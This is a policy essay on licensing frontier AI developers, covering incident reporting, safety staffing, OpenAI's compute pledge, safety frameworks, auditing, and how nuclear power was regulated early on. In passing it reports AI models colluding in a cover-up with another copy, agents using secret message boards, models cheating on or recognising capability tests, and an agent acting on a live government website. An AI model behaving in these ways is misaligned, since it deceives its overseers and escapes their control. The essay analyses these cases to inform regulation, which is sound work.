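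Real counts have the same problem. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Those incidents had already happened, but the developers had only now searched for them. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that officials had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). The figure doesn't show whether attacks rose sharply or victims became better at recognizing them or more willing to report them.

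Drills would also help a regulator interpret the number of reports. If a developer catches 20% of planted incidents and files 20 reports of real ones, the regulator can estimate that about 100 real incidents took place. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than planted ones, but it will be closer than the raw count.

How many of their incidents developers report depends partly on how those who report are treated. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators of more than 80. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state has good reason to object to a gap that large, but a lawyer at another laboratory who read the complaint might well advise against reviewing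 billions of old runs for incidents. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the reporting section of its law offers developers that report no relief from penalties.

Aviation has dealt with incident reporting for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge on the same approach, but the warning had not spread beyond their airline. The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* explains that NASA returns the strip identifying the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within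 ten days, except for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders.

The evidence that incident reporting prevents crashes is indirect. Research in commercial aviation linked more reported incidents with fewer deaths, which fits the idea that open reporting helps, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The reports are good at revealing that a hazard exists, but NASA warns that their number can't show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary.

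Only part of the design would carry over to AI. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but with about ten licensed developers, anyone could guess whose agent had filed a visa application. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic disclosed an incident of this kind in October, in which a model had submitted 20 incomplete forms to a live State Department website. Protection would have to come from the waiver and from sending reports to a body that doesn't issue penalties. The UK committee's proposal for a regulator separate from AISI would make this possible, since AISI could receive the reports, as NASA does, and leave penalties to the regulator.

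GovAI recommends piloting such a safe harbor for AI developers. If its limits followed aviation's, a break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face would probably count as an accident and not be covered. The Medicare breach, which did little lasting harm, is closer to the kind of incident a waiver is meant for. OpenAI would still have lost its protection, because it sent its notice at least 29 days after discovering the breach.

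## Can a license set minimum safety staffing?

A license that requires a company to answer alarms, stop runs and call the regulator also requires people to do that work. A legislature could write that into a license condition in three ways. It could set a minimum number of qualified people, usually in proportion to the work they cover. It could require the company to fill a named post. Or it could reserve a share of the company's budget or computing power for safety.

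### Reactor crews, airline posts and a third of the budget

Nuclear reactors have the clearest staffing minimum. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt a staffing rule in 1983. According to the NRC, every nuclear power unit must always have a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift, enough to handle both normal operation and emergencies.

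Inspectors can check compliance with a minimum staffing rule almost to the second. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a supervisor at the Hope Creek plant who stepped into the office next door in September 1994, leaving the control room without a senior operator with an active license for about 18 seconds. Two months later, at Shearon Harris, both reactor operators left the control room for about four minutes while the reactor was at power. Three of the four people still watching the plant were unlicensed trainees, so the crew was below the minimum.

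US aviation law instead specifies which jobs an airline must fill. Under eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, an airline must have qualified people serving full-time as director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector, or in equivalent positions. The FAA can approve a different set of posts. It checks candidates' résumés against minimum experience requirements, according to FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*. This vetting is narrower than what bank directors go through. The airline must also list each person's duties and authority in its manual and tell the FAA within ten days if a post becomes vacant or someone new takes it.

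A proposed US charter for AI developers would copy this idea by requiring a chief safety officer. To make the officer independent, the rule would also have to specify whom they report to and who can dismiss them.

In the best-known proposal for a budget share, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The commitment would be voluntary, but a legislature could make the same share a license condition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and suggests that the government require developers to reserve one minimum share of their computing power for serving outside customers and another for safety research, preferably conducted in the open. Developers could use the rest to make their models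 more capable.

### Nurses in Queensland

The best evidence that a staffing minimum can save lives comes from hospitals. In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and evening, and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but did not have to follow the ratios. It looked at both groups before the law and two years after.

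The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though that increase could be due to chance. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, with a margin of error from 1% to 14%. The Queensland University of Technology, which took part in the research, estimates that the ratios led to 145 fewer deaths, 255 fewer readmissions and 29,222 fewer days in hospital (QUT, 2021). McHugh and colleagues calculated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

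The researchers could measure the effect because of conditions in hospitals that have no equivalent in AI. Some 160,000 patients passed through the ratio hospitals in the later period, so 145 deaths is about one for every 1,100 patients. Detecting an effect that small takes a lot of data, and deaths in hospital are common enough to provide it. Queensland also recorded admissions in a standard form, which the researchers could link to death records and to a survey of 17,010 nurses. Most importantly, the law covered only some hospitals, so the researchers could compare them with the others.

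Frontier AI has about ten developers and few deaths to count. Incident counts can't replace death counts, because a developer with more safety staff will probably find more of its own incidents.

Even in nursing, the evidence linking staffing levels to patient outcomes is mixed. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*, a 2016 study of US hospitals, described earlier findings as inconclusive. Hospitals also don't always follow legal minimums. In Korea, where the law required two nurses for every five patients, *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* found that about a third of the hospitals studied did not comply.

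### How many people work on AI safety?

Outsiders have had to estimate safety headcounts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety across all organizations, including about 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees at the time, so about half a percent of its staff would have worked on technical safety. Some of these figures are guesses based on the research that companies publish, and they may well be too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

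Staff also leave. Fortune (2024) lists eleven researchers who had left OpenAI by August of that year, including co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week in February 2026. Under a rule like the airline one, a regulator would have learned of such departures within ten days, at least where the person held a named post.

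### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

The closest thing to a real trial of a safety share is a commitment OpenAI made in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members.

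In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work say that it never got close to 20% and that the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as reported by Tech Brew, puts the figure at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, but later said in a letter that it had promised the computing power to AI safety in general, not to that team.

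Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described three possible readings. The table illustrates them for a company whose total computing power is assumed to double every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of the company's compute in year one | Share at the start of year four |
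|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1–2% for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | about 2% |

On the loosest reading of OpenAI's pledge, the 1% to 2% of computing power that the New Yorker reported would have kept the company on schedule until the day it closed the team. Even on the strictest reading, the commitment would shrink to almost nothing relative to OpenAI's total computing power as that total grew, because the pledge was a share of what the company had in 2023. A license condition would need to apply the percentage to current computing power, specify the averaging period, and say which work counts.

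### Who counts as safety staff?

Minimum staffing numbers work for nurses and reactor operators because the state licenses each of them individually, so a hospital can't meet its minimum by giving other staff the title of nurse. The patients and reactors they are responsible for are also easy to count. AI safety has no licensed profession and no agreed unit of work. A legislature could require a minimum number of safety staff per model, per training run, per customer or per thousand chips, and each choice would favor a different developer.

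What counts as safety work is also vague. Alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, clearly count. Security engineers, content moderators and people who test models for dangerous abilities probably should. But an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a company with 3,000 employees had to employ 300 safety staff, it could quickly fill most of those positions by reclassifying existing employees.

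A minimum share of computing power for safety has the same weakness. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. Gan adds that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that honest safety research can make models more capable. An inspector could therefore verify the AI Futures Project's minimum for customers much more easily than its minimum for safety.

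Outsiders can't currently check whether a company meets a required percentage. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. A third of this would be about $2 billion in six months. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from that figure.

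A large minimum would also be hard to meet because there are few technical safety researchers. If ten licensed developers each needed 50, they would need 500 in total, more than four-fifths of all those counted in 2025. The field has been growing by about a fifth each year, and other engineers could retrain, but at first many of the recruits would have to come from universities and from nonprofits such as METR. The rule could therefore leave the organizations that check developers short of staff, and the licensing agency would be trying to hire the same people.

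### When agents do the work

Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work a company does. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if a similar change is happening in safety research, ten researchers with plenty of chips may achieve more than a hundred without them.

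Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem, because automation lets smaller crews run a reactor. A plant that wants fewer operators than the rule requires can apply for an exemption, and the NRC has guidance for checking whether the plant's staffing plan and analysis justify one. An AI license could set a default number of safety staff and allow fewer if the developer shows, for example in drills, that a smaller team working with AI agents does as well.

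The comparison with reactors is limited because reactor automation doesn't try to deceive the operators, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, tried to enlist another copy of itself in a cover-up. Agents could sort alarms and draft reports, but a developer shouldn't be able to count a copy of a model as an independent check on that model.

### Authority before numbers

Superalignment had 25 people and a public promise of computing power from the company, but it couldn't get chips because the executives who decided on its requests also had products and new models to build. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its allocation. Hiring another 25 researchers would not have solved this problem.

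Requiring companies to have a safety director could fix some of this if the law gave the director specific powers, such as the right to stop a run, an allocation of computing power that the head of research can't cut, and direct access to the board. The company could also have to tell the regulator whenever it overrules or dismisses the director. An inspector can check these arrangements by reading contracts, minutes and chip-allocation records, without deciding which research counts as safety research.

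The license should also forbid agreements that keep departing staff quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back former employees' vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company promised to change it. While such terms exist, a regulator can learn very little from a lack of complaints by former staff.

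### Why fifty and not twenty?

The NRC's *Task HF1* describes a plan to derive the minimum crew from analyses of what each job involves, estimates of accident risk, and a survey of how American and foreign plants staffed their control rooms. The basic question was how many tasks a crew must handle at once when something goes wrong.

Part of an AI developer's safety work can be treated the same way. For the people who review alarms, the minimum follows from the workload:

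*reviewers = alarms per month × hours per alarm ÷ hours each reviewer works per month*

Suppose the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier triage example all arrive in one month. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, which requires about 31 people working 160 hours a month. A developer with ten reviewers would leave about two-thirds of the alarms unread. It could hire 21 more people, or improve the monitor until ten were enough. Keeping one person with the power to stop a run on duty around the clock takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40.

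A regulator could defend these numbers to an applicant without knowing how dangerous the applicant's models are. It would only have to judge how quickly somebody must read an alarm, and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in give some idea of that.

This reasoning doesn't extend to research, because nobody knows how much research it would take to make advanced AI safe. Bengio and co-authors accept that technical work might not solve the problem in time. They justify their one-third figure as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, not as an estimate of how much research is needed.

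Gan models a developer that splits its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In the starting scenario, 5% of chips go to safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving chips from customers to safety early cuts that chance to 51% if customers give up services worth about two months of normal supply. Moving chips early works better in the model because safety knowledge reduces every later risk, which suggests that a fixed percentage may be the wrong form for a rule. But Gan makes clear that the starting probability and the effect of safety research are both assumptions. When the starting risk is 25%, the same shift cuts it to 14%. The model shows which facts a regulator would need to choose a percentage, but the most important one, how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger, is still unknown.

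A legislature that wants more safety research could therefore start by requiring developers to report how much they do, using definitions an auditor can apply to all of them. This wouldn't add much bookkeeping. OpenAI was already reassessing teams' computing budgets every quarter when it closed its Superalignment team.

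## Does a documented risk process make a developer safer?

If a regulator can't specify which precautions next year's models will need, it can require each developer to work them out and document them. This approach, called management-based regulation, requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks but lets it choose how. The leading developers already publish such plans, usually called safety frameworks, and a license could require an adequate one.

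### Regulating the plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by when they intervene in a firm's work. A technology rule prescribes equipment or procedures. A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management rule applies earlier, to how the firm plans.

Food safety regulation is a clear example of requiring a documented risk process. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at each step. The plant, not the government, then picks the steps at which it can control the hazards and sets a limit for each one, such as the highest safe temperature in a chiller. It monitors the limits, corrects any breach, finds the cause, and keeps records for inspectors.

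Coglianese and Lazer argued that the best kind of rule depends on how easily the government can measure the harm and how much firms differ from each other and change over time.

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is easy to measure** | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| **Harm is hard to measure** | Technology rule | Management rule |

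A meat inspector can't see bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant, so a performance rule isn't enough on its own. A uniform technology rule would fit badly because plants differ in their ingredients, machines and buildings. The government can still require each firm to use its knowledge of its own plant.

Frontier AI falls into the same category as food plants, though for a slightly different reason. The ten or so leading developers resemble each other more than food plants do, but their methods change within months, and the harms that a license aims to prevent are too rare to measure. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI in general. They compare fixed rules to highway guardrails, which help only if somebody knows where the road goes, and management rules to a dog's leash, which allows exploration but needs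 a person holding the other end. Under management rules, firms would document what a system is for, how it could fail and whom it could hurt, attack it to find weaknesses, and keep revising their plan for managing the risks. Where earlier problems justified it, the regulator could require approval of the plan, which would come close to licensing.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate the point with a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her, while the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible, but it is a judgment made in hindsight about a single accident.

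This approach assumes that a firm understands its own risks better than the government does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that firms can foresee enough when a system chooses its own methods. They compared UK rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services with the EU AI Act. All four rely on the firm to identify risks, install safeguards, watch for failures and then improve the safeguards. Staff can do this only if they can roughly predict what the system will do. OpenAI's staff did not predict the Medicare break-in, and they took weeks to notice it. Even so, OpenAI was in a much better position than any official to find out. Firms' limited foresight is a reason to trust their plans less, but not to have the government write them.

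### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer also modeled when a firm will plan seriously. The firm first decides whether to study its hazards, and then whether to act on what it finds. Acting has a payoff *M* for the firm, which is negative if the fix costs more than it saves. Studying costs *C*. The firm expects a penalty *P₁* if it doesn't study, and *P₂* if it studies but doesn't act. It will act whenever *M* is greater than −*P₂*, and it will study whenever

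*expected payoff from what it finds − C > −P₁*

In their example, a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that, even without a rule. Suppose the regulator forces firms to fix whatever they find, and the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem whose fix would cost the firm $2 million and benefit only the public. The average payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm does better not to run the study.

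A penalty can restore the incentive to do the study, but it has to be large. If the study costs $50,000, the expected penalty for skipping it must exceed $150,000. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine itself must exceed $1.5 million.

An AI developer faces the same temptation with more money at stake, because fixing the problem may mean holding back a model for months while competitors release theirs. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, while Anthropic's computing bill averaged about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026. Losing a license would hurt far more than such a fine, so making the framework a license condition gives a developer a much stronger reason to look for problems, provided the regulator can tell when it hasn't looked.

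### What goes into a framework

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues draw on practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance to set out what a good safety framework should contain. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management.

| Part | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, how it searches for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm |
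| Limits | How much risk it will accept, and measurable signs that a model is close to that level |
| Mitigations | Security for the weights, safeguards on use, and what further evidence of safety it will need |
| Decision rights | Who approves a release, who can object, and who can stop work |
| Records and review | How it logs decisions, who audits them, and when and why it changes the framework |

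The limits are usually if-then rules. A framework might state that if a model completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the developer will release it only when its filters block 99% of test attacks. Stelling and colleagues call the first figure a key risk indicator and the second a key control indicator. A developer that can't reach the second figure should stop development or deployment until it can.

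Here the license depends on capability tests again. The 20% is a test score, and the developer chooses the tasks, sets the threshold and often runs the test. OpenAI used this kind of rule in June when it decided that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of its "Critical" cyber threshold. A model that cheats on tests or recognizes them can mislead a company applying its own limit as easily as a regulator applying a national one.

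Much of the rest of a risk process doesn't depend on a test score. An inspector can find out who has the power to stop a training run, or whether anybody recorded the reasons for a release, without knowing how dangerous the model is. A developer can also adopt some precautions whatever the test shows, which limits the damage if the test is wrong.

The law already requires risk frameworks without making them a condition of permission. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a framework that meets listed criteria, including risk tiers that the companies define by what their models can do. California makes large developers publish a framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York and Illinois will soon impose similar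 duties.

### Evidence from meat, chemicals and pollution

Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that researchers had done relatively few empirical studies of management rules. The existing results are mostly encouraging, but several are weaker than they look.

After American meat and poultry plants adopted HACCP, government sampling found Salmonella about 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. Combined cases of the seven main bacterial foodborne illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they include the effect of everything else that changed. Along with HACCP, the US Department of Agriculture introduced limits on Salmonella and laboratory tests to enforce them, so the improvement may be due as much to a performance rule as to planning.

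The plans were often poor. The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the planning rules in 44 of them, 42 of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. Contamination was falling even though most of the closely checked plans had gaps. An incomplete plan may be much better than none, or something other than the plans may have caused most of the decline.

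In chemical safety, it is also hard to tell how much planning rules helped. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA, the workplace safety agency, didn't issue its planning rule until 1992. Massachusetts requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, and in the 1990s use fell by 41% and emissions by 87%. But other New England states without such a law also did better than the national average.

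Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, had a stronger design. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals, so Bennear could compare changes at plants covered by those laws with changes at plants elsewhere. A national trend, such as cheaper pollution controls, would affect both groups and so would not explain a difference between them. Coglianese and Crum cite the result as evidence that the laws reduced toxic air pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences in when states acted, and found strong evidence that such programs affect how much a plant releases.

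However, firms report these releases themselves. According to the working-paper version, closer monitoring could push the reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that expects nobody to check can report lower releases without polluting less, and an AI developer can do the same with its incident counts.

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that a firm can adopt voluntarily and have an outside body certify. Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,700 US facilities covered by air pollution laws and found that those that had adopted the standard complied better. But firms that were already careful are more likely to seek a voluntary certificate, and researchers can only partly correct for that, so the finding is weaker evidence for compulsory planning than Bennear's comparison of states.

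The Massachusetts law suggests why planning might reduce pollution. It requires firms to write a plan but not to carry it out, yet about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Toxic chemicals cost money, so a firm that studies its use of them often finds savings. In the model's terms, *M* was positive and the firms needed only prompting to look for savings.

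Some safety work at an AI developer also benefits the company. Customers want models that resist hijacking, and the company wants to keep its weights from being stolen. But delaying a profitable model because it might help somebody build a weapon costs the company a great deal and mostly benefits other people. The pollution studies are good evidence that a planning duty would make developers find and fix more ordinary problems, but much weaker evidence that it would make them hold back a model.

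### When the paperwork is complete

A plan can also make people feel safer than they are. On September 2, 2006, a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. BAE Systems had prepared it, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it with the support of an independent adviser, QinetiQ.

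*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that mattered. The safety case left over 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". People at every stage had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as documenting that safety. QinetiQ had not read the reports it was supposed to check.

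Several AI developers now write safety cases or similar documents. A developer's run of releases without incident resembles the Nimrod aircraft's record of safe flights, and people with such a record may be tempted to write a safety case around the conclusion they already hold.

### How developers' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, giving a supporting quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

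They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice in the group on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (mitigations) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (limits) | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the typical company and the best one is largest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Top scores were lowest for risk limits. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Developers can borrow governance practices from other industries fairly easily,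 but setting a good limit requires knowledge about AI risk that no one yet has.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. This gap was serious in 2026, when OpenAI's agents used secret message boards, which a checklist of weapons and hacking risks would not have covered.

These scores measure what companies promise on paper, not what they do or how well it works. A company with excellent practices but a short document would score badly. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos is one of the raters. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Nobody has shown that developers with higher scores cause less harm, so a regulator couldn't justify licensing only those that score above 30%.

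It may be more useful for a regulator to require practices that at least one of a developer's competitors already follows, such as naming an executive responsible for risk. The developer would find it hard to argue that such a requirement was impossible, and the regulator would not first have to work out how much governance is enough.

### Loose wording and the right to rewrite

Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development. Coglianese and Lazer foresaw the same difficulty in official rules. The Massachusetts regulations require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, but an inspector would struggle to tell when an effort stops being reasonable. The US Environmental Protection Agency instead lists eight situations that a chemical plant's operating instructions must cover,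 from startup to emergency shutdown. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such a list, but a longer list leaves the firm less freedom to choose its own methods.

A dispute in February 2026 shows how loose wording hinders enforcement. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The wording, which OpenAI had written itself, allowed both readings.

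A developer can change its own safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

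Anthropic openly rewrote the framework that had just received the highest score. It argued that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careless one takes the lead, and the pause may not make anyone safer. But every developer can say the same about the others. Stelling and colleagues had warned that several companies already measured their risks against competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

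This is a good argument for putting the duty to pause in a license. A license would also bind competitors within the country's reach, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge. It could limit how developers rewrite their frameworks, too. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while American officials, who have fewer staff per plant, check them later. With only about ten developers to oversee, an AI regulator could use the Canadian method. It could let a licensee strengthen its framework at any time but require approval before weakening it.

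A regulator would sometimes struggle to tell whether a change weakens a framework. Removing a promise to pause clearly does, but replacing an old hacking test with a newer one and a different pass mark might strengthen or weaken the limit. The regulator would need to understand both tests to know which. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. If companies had to log each change and the reason for it, outsiders could at least question the change.

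### What an auditor can confirm

An auditor can ask whether a process exists, whether the developer followed it and whether it was adequate. For example, a framework might promise that staff will review every alarm about a model's behavior within 24 hours.

| Question | What the auditor examines | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the process exist? | Written procedures, appointments, working tools | The rule, a staff schedule and an alarm queue |
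| Did the developer follow it? | Dated records, interviews, samples | Whether staff reviewed a sample of alarms in time |
| Was it adequate? | How harm happens, and how well the precaution prevents it | Whether 24 hours is soon enough to stop a dangerous agent |

The first question takes a few days of reading and interviews. The second can be answered by sampling, which financial auditors do routinely. If an auditor picks 59 alarms at random and finds that each was reviewed on time, the auditor can rule out, by the same arithmetic as for clean releases, that more than about 5% of reviews were late. For rare decisions, such as major releases, the auditor can examine all of them. The main difficulty is getting access to the records, which the developer holds.

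In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company. They recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An audit under a license granted today would therefore still depend partly on the developer's honesty, which the fitness condition can test only roughly.

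They want auditors to have access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, under strict confidentiality. They also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and software. They propose auditing slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, reviewing again after a major release or incident, and monitoring the rest automatically. The annual audits that Illinois requires could cover the slow-changing matters but would miss much of what happens between audits.

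The certifier's independence is another problem. Coglianese and Lazer pointed out that a certifier whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to watch the certifier as well as the firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and a public body to oversee the auditors. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from a larger market, but the safeguards are still sensible. Formal independence doesn't help if the independent party doesn't read the safety documents, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows.

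Even diligent auditors find it hardest to judge whether a plan is adequate. The Agriculture Department kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its HACCP plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to review, but its reviewers could not draw on decades of research into how the harm occurs, as a microbiologist reviewing a chicken plant can.

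An auditor can answer some questions about adequacy without a validated capability test. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an auditor can say that a promise to review alarms within a week is too slow. But a rule might require no extra safeguards for a model that scores below 20% on hacking tasks. To call that rule adequate, an auditor would have to know that such models rarely help to cause serious harm, and only a validated test could show that.

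An auditor can still look for faults that can be found without validated capability tests. Counting the open hazards in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft would have shown that it was unfinished. In an AI developer's risk process, the equivalent faults would be a listed danger with no test or safeguard, a release that went ahead after the responsible executive objected, or a threshold that the developer raised in the week a model was about to cross it.

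## How were reactors and gene splicing controlled before their risks could be measured?

Regulators of earlier technologies also judged precautions without knowing how well they worked. For about 20 years the US government licensed nuclear power plants without a usable estimate of how often one would have a serious accident. In the 1970s it also set rules for gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms, before anyone knew whether the resulting organisms could cause disease. Later evidence showed which of these early rules were sound.

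### Reactors in the 1950s and 1960s

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. A company that wanted a construction permit had to give "reasonable assurance" that its plant would run "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the AEC couldn't write universal standards for such a new technology, so it judged each application separately, with advice from a panel of outside experts. In 1956 the panel's chairman told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

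A decision that year showed how much freedom this gave the AEC. A group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Its design was much more advanced than those of earlier applicants, and the panel said it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit and added the word "conditional" to it. One commissioner explained that waiting for assurance might delay an important program.

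Over time the AEC came to rely on a few general rules, including the "maximum credible accident". Engineers chose the worst accident they thought could really happen and required the plant to withstand it, instead of asking how likely each possible accident was. They treated anything worse as not credible, so an applicant didn't have to plan for it. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown and can melt if the water around it drains away. According to *Book Review*, an online review of Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, the AEC's worst case was therefore the largest coolant pipe suddenly breaking in half. Mounfield notes that the choice varied with the type of reactor.

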